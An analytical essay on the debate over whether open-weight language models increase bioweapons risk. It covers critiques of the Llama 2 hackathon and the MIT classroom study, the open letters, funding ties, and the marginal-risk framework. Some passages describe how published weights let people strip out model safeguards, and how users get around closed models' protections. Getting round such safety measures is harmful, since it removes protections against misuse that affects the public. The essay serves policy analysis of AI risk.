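The substitution principle requires evidence that language models can or will provide information that people can't easily get from other sources, such as the internet or textbooks. An encyclopaedia explains how to make gunpowder, so preventing a model from explaining it gains nothing. The blocker principle requires evidence that a lack of this information is a significant part of what stops people from making biological weapons. 1a3orn argued that the main obstacle to making nuclear weapons is probably access to refined uranium, so governments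 can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had made a similar argument about biology, that developing a working weapon is far harder than acquiring the basic knowledge. 1a3orn found it strange that people so worried about bioweapons had shown no interest in this work.

To illustrate the blocker principle, 1a3orn supposed that a lack of knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty of making a weapon, so a model could remove only 0.1% of the difficulty. This arithmetic is misleading because every stage of an attack has to succeed, which means the chances of success at each stage multiply. If a model raises someone's chance of getting through the planning stage from 10% to 50%, the whole attack becomes five times as likely to succeed, however hard the later stages are. But if the later stages are so hard that the overall chance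 was one in a million without the model, five in a million is still very small. So the principle holds in a weaker form, and the importance of help with planning depends on how many people try and how likely they are to complete the other stages.

The substitution principle depends heavily on the word "easily". 1a3orn counted another source as a substitute if using it meant "only a little inconvenience". Gopal and colleagues thought that such inconvenience kept many people from trying, and a commenter on LessWrong made the same objection. Both sides accepted that the information was public, but they disagreed about how much it matters that a model makes it easier to use, which an experiment could measure.

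### An audit of the citations

1a3orn then checked every source that Seger and colleagues had cited on biological risk against the two conditions. Some provided only background. Two described systems that used GPT-4 to plan chemistry experiments, and human experts had built 17 specialised tools for the model to use in one of those systems. 1a3orn argued that a person who could assemble such a system probably didn't need the language model.

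Other citations led to documents from AI companies. Seger and colleagues cited OpenAI's GPT-4 report to support the claim that models could reduce the expertise needed to make dangerous pathogens. In the relevant passage 1a3orn found, OpenAI reported that the model had re-engineered some biochemical compounds that were publicly available online. If anything, this suggested that the model added little to what was already on the internet. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best evidence in the set, and "more than zero evidence", but objected that nobody outside the company could see the data behind them.

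That left two research papers. In a survey, Sandbrink speculated about how language models might help, but left open how much better they were than search engines and described the risks as largely speculative. The other paper reported a classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues. Seger and colleagues had cited it twice, once for the claim that models could reduce the expertise needed for dangerous virology and once as an example of models that could materially assist weapons development. 1a3orn complained that Soice and colleagues did not even discuss whether the students could have found the same things online. After a handful of searches, 1a3orn thought most of the alarming material was easy for a non-expert to find.

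The audit showed that there was much less published evidence than the number of citations suggested. Several sources that looked independent cited each other or relied on the same one-hour exercise at MIT. This does not show that the risk was small, because a study without a control group can't reliably show whether a model adds a lot or nothing. 1a3orn also raised the possibility that Open Philanthropy, the main funder of this research, had wanted a particular answer.

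Gopal and colleagues' paper appeared while 1a3orn was writing, and 1a3orn criticised it in a similar way. 1a3orn wrote that the hackathon was irrelevant to an argument that future models would make information dangerously easy to get, because it only showed a current model doing roughly what Google does, perhaps less accurately. 1a3orn rewrote the paper's defence with "Google search" in place of language models, as if search engines had just been invented, and every sentence still made sense. Few people would think the rewritten passage justified outlawing search engines. The parody shows that convenience alone does not justify a restriction, but it leaves open whether a much better model would be dangerous in a way that Google is not.

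In a revised version of the paper published on 1 November, the team changed the abstract's warning about releasing the weights of "advanced foundation models" to one about "future, more capable" models, which made the distinction between present and future models clearer. 1a3orn objected to a different change, the new statement that training Spicy on public virology papers had not appreciably improved its accuracy or capabilities. Critics had pointed out that the team gave Spicy this training and then treated its knowledge of virology as a danger of the model.

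If that is correct, it answers the criticism, because Spicy's knowledge must have come from Llama 2. But the paper describes no comparison of Spicy with and without the extra training, so readers could not check the statement, and 1a3orn concluded that the paper had been edited to avoid a criticism. 1a3orn also argued that the statement was good news for open models, because if training a model on virology papers adds so little, a developer could leave virology out of the training data and publish the weights safely. However, one $20 training run on a model that already knew some virology is weak evidence for that conclusion.

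### Replies from the authors

A co-author of the hackathon paper, posting as a_g, replied beneath 1a3orn's essay and conceded the main point, that without a group using only Google, the paper did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. The co-author agreed that such a group would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed having one but decided against it "for various reasons", and was considering whether to run one afterwards.

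But a_g stood by the argument about future models. Language models are useful, a_g argued, because they act as cheap experts who can explain a concept or help design an experiment. When a_g started working in a synthetic biology laboratory, most of the questions that came up were about things like which protocol to use to check that an earlier step had worked, rather than how to hold a pipette, and a model could now answer many of them. Jefferson and colleagues call this kind of knowledge weak tacit knowledge. a_g asked the sceptics whether they would also bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years, and if not, why weapons research should be different.

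1a3orn replied that most laboratory questions are innocent in themselves, so a closed model will answer them as readily as an open one. If the danger comes from ordinary laboratory advice, keeping weights closed does little to prevent it, and a consistent policy would have to stop all models from teaching biotechnology. a_g suggested checking the identity of people who use closed models and adding safeguards on the most dangerous topics. A company that runs a closed model can also review a customer's questions together and notice when a series of innocent ones suggests a dangerous purpose. Nobody can do this with a model that runs on a private computer. How much safer these measures make closed models depends on how well companies carry them out, and neither side offered evidence on that.

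They also disagreed about how to weigh the dangers of open models against the benefits. 1a3orn had written that if open AI sped up cures for several kinds of cancer, this could easily be worth a hundred attacks like the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. a_g replied that 1a3orn was counting the future benefits of open models but only their present dangers, although a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably also be good enough to help with viruses. a_g also thought anthrax was the wrong comparison, because the fear was of a contagious disease.

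### Whether anyone had asked for a ban

1a3orn had described Seger and colleagues' paper as "arguing that we should ban powerful open source LLMs". Several commenters disputed this, saying that the paper did not recommend banning existing models. In a footnote, Seger and colleagues had said that they did not claim existing models were too risky and made no prediction about the next generation. One commenter was frustrated that open-source advocates kept arguing against a claim about current systems that "nobody serious" was making. Another replied that one of the hackathon paper's authors had said that same week that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth.

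1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but thought that Seger and colleagues had been unclear about it too. A footnote in their paper disclaims any prediction, which is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that it is "prudent to assume" the next generation could be capable enough to make some extreme risks real. They also proposed measures for developers and governments to start on soon. One of Seger's co-authors agreed that 1a3orn's criticism of the biological sources and of how strongly the paper had stated its case was valid. 1a3orn had also treated the paper as representative because people in AI policy had praised it, but another commenter pointed out that the four people cited were all among its authors.

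Commenters also pointed out that Gopal and colleagues wanted liability and insurance, whereas 1a3orn had written as if they wanted to criminalize open models. 1a3orn replied that the insurance requirement would amount to a ban, and expected that if the government had required such insurance for all open-source software in 1995, 99.9% of it would never have been released. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gopal and colleagues wanted premiums to fall to zero for models that posed no catastrophic risk, and nearly all software in 1995 would have met that standard. But a volunteer project might struggle to pay for the tests needed to prove that it did. The commenters had also overlooked that the proposal included "severe criminal penalties" for releasing weights without insurance.

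### Criticism from inside SecureBio

Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio with several of the people who wrote the hackathon paper, assessed it in a personal post on 1 November, *Public Weights?* (Kaufman, 2023). He wrote that the paper was split between two claims. The first was that publishing a model's weights lets others easily remove its safeguards. The second was that current models without safeguards already help people find the key information needed to cause a pandemic.

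Kaufman thought the paper demonstrated the claim about safeguards pretty well, but the team could have shown this by asking the model questions. A hackathon with participants and a time limit makes sense only as a test of whether the model helps people, and that test needed a control group without a model. Kaufman did not think adding a control group would make the test perfect, since a real attacker could also take a biology class or pay an expert for advice.

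He shared his colleagues' fears about the future. Instructions for making the virus were scattered around the internet and hard for most people to put together, but he expected that within a few years a good open model would give anyone with a powerful graphics card a virologist's help, whatever their purpose. This also saddened him, because he thought that restricting everyone to a few cautious companies' models would waste much of the technology's potential. But he saw no other way to avoid disaster unless someone invented safeguards that were hard to remove.

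Kaufman guessed that people without a language model would have done quite a bit worse than the hackathon's participants, but bettors on a prediction market put the chance of that result at 17%. Informed people thus still disagreed about a difference the study might have measured.

But a control group of the same size would not have settled the question. When none of 17 people succeed at a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 16%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If another 17 people had used only a search engine and all failed, at least five of the 17 with the model would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Scoring partial progress, which the team's checklist made possible, would have detected smaller differences. *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (freedomandutility, 2023) called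 for better-designed experiments on frontier models. a_g hoped that more rigorous work, including a study by RAND, would bring an answer within months.

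## How open-source developers and academics organised

People who built and used open models began publicly defending them before anyone warned the Senate about bioweapons. Over the next nine months they wrote several open letters, mostly about scientific access, competition and control over AI, with little or nothing about biology.

The letter that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley sent Meta in June 2023 provoked the first reactions. VentureBeat asked researchers and executives about it, and they responded to the senators' own concerns, such as spam. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used spam filter and whose company Together had made an open copy of LLaMA's training data, said spammers had much cheaper ways of writing their messages. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could misuse LLaMA but did not consider its release an unacceptable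 risk. The model was smaller and less capable than the best closed ones, and an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since released an open model that he thought was better. He preferred regulating the use of a technology to regulating access to it. His reasons for accepting LLaMA's release were good, but they would not have applied to an open model more capable than any other.

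Others distrusted the senators' motives. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor, thought that Microsoft, acting through OpenAI, was as frightened of open models as it had been of the free operating system Linux in the 1990s. VentureBeat reported no evidence that OpenAI or Microsoft was involved in the letter. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that senators can restrict open models without passing a law if they frighten the companies that host them.

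### The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness

In the week of the British summit, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published an open letter titled *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The statement conceded that malicious people could abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers could deploy them badly, but said the same was true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny made technology safer. It called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control was the only protection against society-wide harm. It also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

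The statement mentions neither biological weapons nor the problem that developers can't recall published weights. Seger and colleagues had argued a month earlier that outside scrutiny helps less with AI models than with ordinary software. Researchers might well discover that a published model gives dangerous advice, but that would not remove the copies people already have.

More than 1,500 people signed within about a week, and the total later reached 1,821. They included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, three people from the French developer Mistral, two from Hugging Face and a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, both longtime critics of large technology companies, also signed. So did the digital ministers of France and Taiwan, a lawyer from the Electronic Frontier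 Foundation and the security expert Bruce Schneier.

The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI. Their signatures are therefore good evidence of wide support for openness in general, but they don't show how many signatories would have published the weights of a model that could coach a beginner in virology, or how many had considered the question.

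In *A Third Way on AI* (2023), posted a few days after the summit, Mozilla said it wanted well-designed regulation and stronger competition policy as well as open source, and it welcomed much of President Biden's executive order. But it accused some people of using the fear of existential risk to propose rules that would shut down open-source AI, and it warned against shutting it down because of "speculative fears".

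The next day Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, gave the Senate a written submission on privacy and liability. In *AI Insight Forum*, Surman (2023) asked for binding rules that would also apply to open-source developers, but opposed a restrictive licensing regime, which he argued would let a few dominant companies control access to AI. He wanted the law to spread liability among everyone who builds and deploys a system, without leaving non-profit projects too afraid of lawsuits to work. Gopal and colleagues, by contrast, had proposed making whoever releases the weights liable for a catastrophe, regardless of who caused it.

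### The investors' letter to President Biden

At about the same time, a16z organised a letter to the president. The signatories included the chief executives of Mistral, the coding company Replit and the online retail company Shopify, according to the Washington Post's *Big Tech wants AI regulation. The rest of Silicon Valley is skeptical* (2023). Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, objected that the executive order's requirements to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. In the same article, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that exaggerated fears were giving governments cover to regulate, and that he found it hard to see how humanity could go extinct. His argument addressed the most extreme claims about AI but not the concern about bioweapons, because a pandemic could kill millions of people without coming close to causing extinction.

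Colin McNamara, an engineer who signed the letter, summarised it on his website in *Open Source AI* (2023). He complained about the order's broad definitions and said that open models let anyone find biases and vulnerabilities. He added that restrictions would endanger America's lead in innovation and its financial and military future. Neither his summary nor the Washington Post's article mentions biological weapons.

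The letter's signatories wrongly told the president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, researchers' inability to explain how a model reaches its conclusions, and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It written by critics of the AI industry, quotes Neel Nanda, who led research on this problem at Google DeepMind, as saying that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Casado later admitted that it was, as did the programmer John Carmack, who said he had signed the letter without proofreading it and did not care much about that issue.

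LeCun, who knew the field, had also signed. People sign open letters because they support the general position, and may not check every sentence. A long list of eminent signatories is therefore weak evidence for any particular technical claim in a letter, whether about black boxes or pathogens.

### The letter to the Commerce Department

Biden's order also required the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights. In March 2024, just before the deadline for comments, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, organised a joint letter to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), was more careful than the previous autumn's statement. Its signatories, 23 organisations and 24 academics, did not claim that openness was always beneficial and said it might sometimes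 make risks worse. They asked the government to base policy on marginal risk, citing an analysis by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, several of whom also signed the letter.

The signatories used disinformation to explain marginal risk. They argued that anyone who says open models make disinformation easier to spread should compare those models with closed image generators and Photoshop. Biological risk appears only in a footnote, which quotes a suggestion that the best place to intervene may be further downstream, for example by screening buyers of genetic sequences. For a reader worried about bioweapons, this was the most useful suggestion in any of the letters, because screening works whichever model an attacker has used.

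The signatories also argued that broad export controls on weights could damage the economy, prove impractical and violate free speech rights. They based the free speech argument on court decisions from around 2000 that treated encryption code as protected expression. Judges might not extend this to weights, which are numbers that people can't read the way programmers read code. The signatories also asked the government to consult the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science, not only those responsible for national security.

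No large AI company signed, but some of the academics had ties to companies. Pineau, who had signed the Joint Statement as a Meta employee five months earlier, now signed as a professor at McGill University. Percy Liang signed for Stanford, while the a16z podcast *Making the Most of Open Source in AI* lists him under both Stanford and Together AI, Prakash's company. Both affiliations were accurate in each case, and readers would have needed to know both to judge how independent the academics were.

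### Different reasons for supporting open models

The signatories of these letters agreed on less than their joint appearances suggested. Mozilla wanted binding rules for AI, while a16z objected even to reporting requirements. Some competition campaigners distrusted Meta as much as OpenAI. In December 2023, Tech Oversight published a letter in which advocates warned the White House that big technology companies, of which Meta was one of the largest, would use AI to entrench their dominance (Tech Oversight, 2023).

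Their reasons also apply differently to a model that really is dangerous. Researchers who want to study a model might manage with the special access that Seger and colleagues proposed, although the company would then choose who could examine its product. A start-up can't build a business on that access, so the competition argument requires publishing the weights. The national competitiveness argument is that if American companies stop publishing weights, developers will use other countries' models instead. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* reports that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools are using Chinese ones. If that is roughly right, an American ban would also do less to keep capable models away from terrorists.

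Someone could accept that restriction has all of these drawbacks and still think a pandemic would be worse. Distrust of the leading companies is a reason to examine their claims more closely, but it does not show that the claims are wrong. Only doubt about the biology itself, if justified, removes the case for restriction. The Joint Statement does not raise that doubt, and the Commerce letter barely mentions it. 1a3orn's essay stated it at length, as did several researchers who spoke to Politico.

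### Politico's reports on Open Philanthropy

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* examined how the other side was funded. Open Philanthropy, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Each of the three senators who ran the AI forums with Schumer also had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

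Open Philanthropy also funded the think tanks that advised Congress. In spring 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. It had also given $97 million to CSET, the Georgetown centre, in two grants, the first made before the centre launched in 2019. In April 2023 a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a proposal for a licensing law that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

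Open Philanthropy and RAND had financial and personal ties to companies that sold closed models. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had just joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who signed the Joint Statement a few weeks later, feared that experts funded in this way would help bring in licences that only a few companies could afford.

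Those named rejected the charge. Horizon's director said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that no particular worldview was expected. RAND said its rules prevented funders from influencing its findings, and that Alstott had wanted secrecy because his draft was unfinished. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was working on his licensing plan. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity.

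Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, also disputed that the rules would help the leading companies. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the companies that build them and so give smaller competitors an advantage. Raji and others replied that rich companies can absorb such costs more easily. Who is right depends partly on where the law sets its threshold. But Levine's argument overlooks start-ups that depend on someone else's open model. They would never need a licence themselves, but they would suffer if the rules led Meta to stop publishing its models.

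Politico's follow-up, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, covered the biology in more detail. Raji was angry about a study by Open Philanthropy-funded researchers that suggested language models could greatly accelerate the development of bioweapons. She said anyone who looked into it would find all the material was available through Google. Two biosecurity researchers said they had seen little or no evidence that current or future models would significantly raise the risk. They asked for anonymity because groups linked to the same movement funded their employers.

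Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that people had called its work on pandemics speculative before Covid-19. He said that data on potential catastrophes are always limited because they haven't happened yet, and that this doesn't make the concerns unfounded. His reply is a fair defence of funding research into rare disasters, but it doesn't explain why the studies people were citing had left out a comparison with a search engine, which researchers could have made without waiting for a catastrophe.

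### Who paid for the biology papers

1a3orn had traced the same funder through the citations in Seger and colleagues' policy paper. According to *Propaganda or Science*, Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two people behind the classroom exercise worked, and $77,000 to Sandbrink, who wrote the survey. It had given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the policy paper.

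1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous and, by bad luck, funded experiments that could not answer the question, whose results policy writers then overstated. Or it might have wanted open models banned and paid for studies good enough to cite in a footnote. 1a3orn thought the real explanation could be somewhere between the two, but deeply doubted that the research was meant to find the truth.

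Several people who commented on the essay had inside knowledge of its subject, the funder Open Philanthropy. One had worked for an organisation that it supported for a year and a half, and could recall only one project that Open Philanthropy had suggested. The commenter also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded the Future of Humanity Institute, whose researcher had written the paper that 1a3orn cited on the other side. CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding, yet its 2023 explainer supported the sceptics on how much information was already available. These examples count against the idea that the funder dictated conclusions.

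A funder can shape a debate by choosing which questions to pay for, even if it never interferes with the answers. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, told Politico that when she worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors had pressed staff to concentrate on global catastrophic risks in order to win more grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats had begun long before its first grant from Open Philanthropy. The anonymous researchers also raise the possibility that people who depended on the money kept their doubts to themselves, though outsiders can't tell how many did.

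A SecureBio employee instead said the public evidence was thin because people who work on biological risk often rely on information they think would be dangerous to publish, and admitted that this makes mistakes hard to catch. 1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking new laws on the basis of secret evidence should hold its public reasoning to an unusually high standard and pay trusted critics to work with it. *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* was posted on a forum for effective altruism, the movement closest to Open Philanthropy. One commenter on the post argued that either of 1a3orn's explanations would be a reason to stop supporting the funder.

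### Commercial interests in open models

The defenders of open models had financial interests too. Meta made its money from advertising, not from selling access to a language model, so it lost little by giving Llama away. A good free model also made it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge for theirs. In December 2023 Meta formed an alliance with IBM to promote open-source AI. The month before, IBM's head of government affairs had told reporters that open-source developers believed there was "a cabal to kill open-source AI".

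Investors stood to gain more directly. In a later submission to the government, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a16z described itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. It has also promoted a podcast episode on why open-source AI is "not just ideology, but business strategy". Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, told Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) that the executive order's approach to open source was "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". The rules he was criticising affected his own investments. Surman had warned the Senate that many actors used openness as a facade for their own interests, and said that the law should treat a small non-profit differently from a large company that releases models as part of its business strategy.

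There was money on both sides of the dispute. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) set Politico's findings beside the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. That sum can't be compared directly with Open Philanthropy's grants, because it covers every subject the companies lobbied on and most of the companies were not campaigning for open models.

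Both sides' funding was open to criticism, but that doesn't show whose claims about pathogens were right. Researchers showed that a16z's statement about black boxes was false by pointing to the state of their field, and it would have been false whoever made it. The Llama 2 hackathon's lack of a control group is likewise a fault whoever paid for it. Funding matters more when readers can't check for the errors it might encourage, as with Anthropic's unpublished tests, and less when the data are public and the study could have gone either way. 1a3orn's best objection to the biology papers was that their design could not have shown open models to be safe. RAND, which had taken Open Philanthropy's money, was by then running a study with a control group, which could have shown this.

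### New alliances in 2026

Companies' positions also changed with their circumstances. In 2023 Microsoft's president had supported licensing AI, and Weber had accused the company of being afraid of open models. In July 2026, after a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones, Microsoft led a campaign against restrictions. The original version of the campaign's letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Mozilla, Mistral and a16z. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by early August, including OpenAI, which signed later. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Google and Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded.

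This time the signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including that developers lose control of weights once they release them. But they discussed only cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, and did not mention biology.

Anthropic did not sign. Critics accused it of protecting its closed models from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. But he doubted that wide access would help defenders more than attackers in biology, because a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute even if all went well. He wanted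 mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

The two camps by then agreed on one biological measure. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter with Alexandr Wang, who led AI at Meta. They asked for a law requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders and check customers, because AI might erode the knowledge barriers that had kept biological weapons out of reach. The signatories of the Commerce letter had suggested much the same idea in a footnote two years earlier.

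## The marginal-risk framework and its critics

The letter to the Commerce Department took its idea of marginal risk from two publications by researchers at Stanford and Princeton.

### The Stanford brief

In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a brief Stanford published in December 2023, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues asked how much open models increase risk relative to closed models or to older technologies such as search engines. They reviewed the harms most often blamed on open models, from disinformation to voice-cloning scams, and found little rigorous evidence of marginal risk for most of them. The clearest exception was sexual imagery of real people and of children, where open image generators had already caused documented harm. They pointed out that licensing the most expensive models would not address this, because image generators are far cheaper to train.

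Bommasani and colleagues called the evidence on biological risk weak. They objected that studies reporting dangerous answers from language models did not acknowledge that the same information was on Wikipedia and in publications of the US National Academies. That is a fair criticism of the MIT classroom exercise, which their brief linked to, but not of the Llama 2 hackathon, whose organisers had conceded that the information was public. They added that an attacker would still have to do the laboratory work, so safeguards at later stages, such as screening people who order DNA, might work better. These two arguments closely resemble 1a3orn's substitution and blocker principles.

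Bommasani and colleagues cautioned that limited evidence "does not mean that open foundation models pose no risk", only that policy needed more rigorous analysis. In practice, their position still favoured publication, because developers could keep releasing weights while the analysis was under way.

### Five properties and six steps

Nine of the brief's ten authors wrote the longer paper with 16 others and presented it as a position paper. It appeared in February 2024, and a leading machine-learning conference accepted it that summer. Kapoor and colleagues included academics, civil society researchers and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, all three of which had a stake in open development.

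They began with five properties that set open models apart: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run on users' own machines, and the developer's inability to withdraw them or monitor their use. Some monitoring is still possible because many people run open models through commercial hosting companies, which know which models their customers use.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the risks in six steps, adapting a method that computer security specialists use to think through possible attacks. For each of seven kinds of misuse, they chose one earlier study and scored how fully it had dealt with each step. For biology, they chose the hackathon paper by Gopal and colleagues.

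| Step | What an analysis should establish | Score for the hackathon paper |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who might attack, with what resources and by what method | Clear |
| Existing risk | How serious the threat is without open models | Absent |
| Existing defences | What already stops such attacks, and how well | Partial |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add, given those defences | Absent |
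| Ease of defence | Whether new or better defences could offset the addition | Absent |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Absent |

The hackathon paper received its partial score because it mentioned some obstacles, such as people's existing immunity to old viruses, but not controls on materials and equipment. Kapoor and colleagues marked it down on marginal risk because it made no comparison with the internet and assumed that closed models were safer without examining how easily users get around their safeguards. They also found no evidence in it that its proposed remedies, liability and insurance, would work.

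These criticisms are reasonable, though the scoring is a little harsh because the paper's main question was about future models. One study is a small sample of the biosecurity literature. But the classroom exercise would not have scored much better, and outsiders could not have scored Anthropic's tests at all because the company had not published the data.

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The complete one, on computer-generated images of child abuse, estimated how common such images already were, described the laws and moderation that dealt with them, and traced most of them to an open image generator whose watermarking users had disabled. Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two kinds of misuse themselves, and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for faked sexual images of real people. The framework can therefore count against open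 models when somebody has collected the evidence.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that research was "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open models, including in biology. That finding is compatible with a marginal risk of zero or a large one. Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study was not necessarily flawed, but that it could not show an increased risk by itself.

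They also listed the framework's limits. It cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. It covers only kinds of harm that people have already thought of. It also does not settle who has to supply the missing evidence, although the paper's advice to governments does. The paper advises policymakers to consider further measures only after researchers have reduced the uncertainty, and only if the marginal risk proves large enough to worry about. Someone who accepts the whole framework could still reject that advice and ask developers to supply the evidence before they publish.

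### An example with invented figures

Suppose that ten groups a year attempt a biological attack. Each has a 0.5 chance of finding the information it needs, and a group with the information has a 0.01 chance of succeeding in the laboratory. These figures are invented. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average. If a developer then publishes a model that raises the chance of finding the information to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the expected number becomes 10 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 a year, or about one every 11 years.

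A defender of open models will point out that the model has added only 0.04 expected attacks a year, and that 99 in 100 groups with the right information still fail. Even perfect information could not raise the expected number of attacks above 0.10 a year. If better screening of DNA orders halved the chance that a group with the right information succeeds, the expected number would fall to 0.045, lower than before the model existed.

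People worried about open models will reply that attacks have become 80% more frequent and that each could be a catastrophe. If a successful attack killed a million people, another invented figure, the extra 0.04 attacks would add 40,000 expected deaths a year. The increase would be one expected death every five years if an attack killed five people, as the anthrax letters did in 2001.

Both descriptions are accurate, but the percentage is less useful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For bioweapons, the most important absolute figure is the number of deaths rather than the number of attacks, and it depends on whether the agent is contagious.

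The example also rests on two unstated assumptions, which bias the result in opposite directions. The first is that information and laboratory skill are independent, so groups that needed the model's help are as skilled in the laboratory as those that didn't. This is unlikely, because a trained virologist needs little help with either. If the few groups able to do the laboratory work would all have found the information anyway, the model adds nothing. The second assumption is that the model helps only with information. If its advice also doubled the chance of success in the laboratory, the expected number would be 0.18, and if the better odds then led twice as many groups to try, it would be 0.36. Much of the disagreement about real models is over which assumption is less accurate.

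### A baseline that moves

The size of the increase also depends on what the open model is compared with. The example compared it with a world with no such model. If a badly protected closed model already gave attackers a 0.9 chance of finding the information, publishing an open one would add nothing. If the closed model's safeguards kept that chance down to 0.6, publishing the open one would add 0.03 attacks a year.

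Critics of the framework worry that small marginal risks add up when each new model is compared with the one before it. If each release raises the expected number of attacks by 5%, every developer can truthfully report a negligible marginal risk, but after 15 releases the expected number has doubled. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare this to the frog that fails to notice the water heating up. They also found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models, so even honest assessments may not be comparable.

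Developers already follow this practice. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss before publishing its weights, it put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how much the model added to existing technology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a comparison with closed models and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Each of those models became part of the baseline when its developer released it. Some companies have gone further and reserved the right to weaken their own safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI thinks marginal risk is a sensible measure in general. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also counted the models they expected from competitors, each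 could behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* compares such a company to a careless laboratory with a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. Other laboratories' carelessness would not make this one acceptable. A commenter imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%. Removing any one developer lowers it only to 96%, so each can say that its marginal contribution is about three percentage points. Those contributions add up to less than a tenth of the total risk, so nobody appears responsible for the rest.

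The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is still useful to a developer deciding whether to publish a model, because earlier models exist and nobody can recall them. Withholding a model no more capable than those people have already downloaded would protect no one. A law applies to many releases at once, so for a legislator the relevant comparison is between the risk with the law and the risk without it, across all the models it would affect. A national law cannot affect models from other countries, however, so those remain in the baseline.

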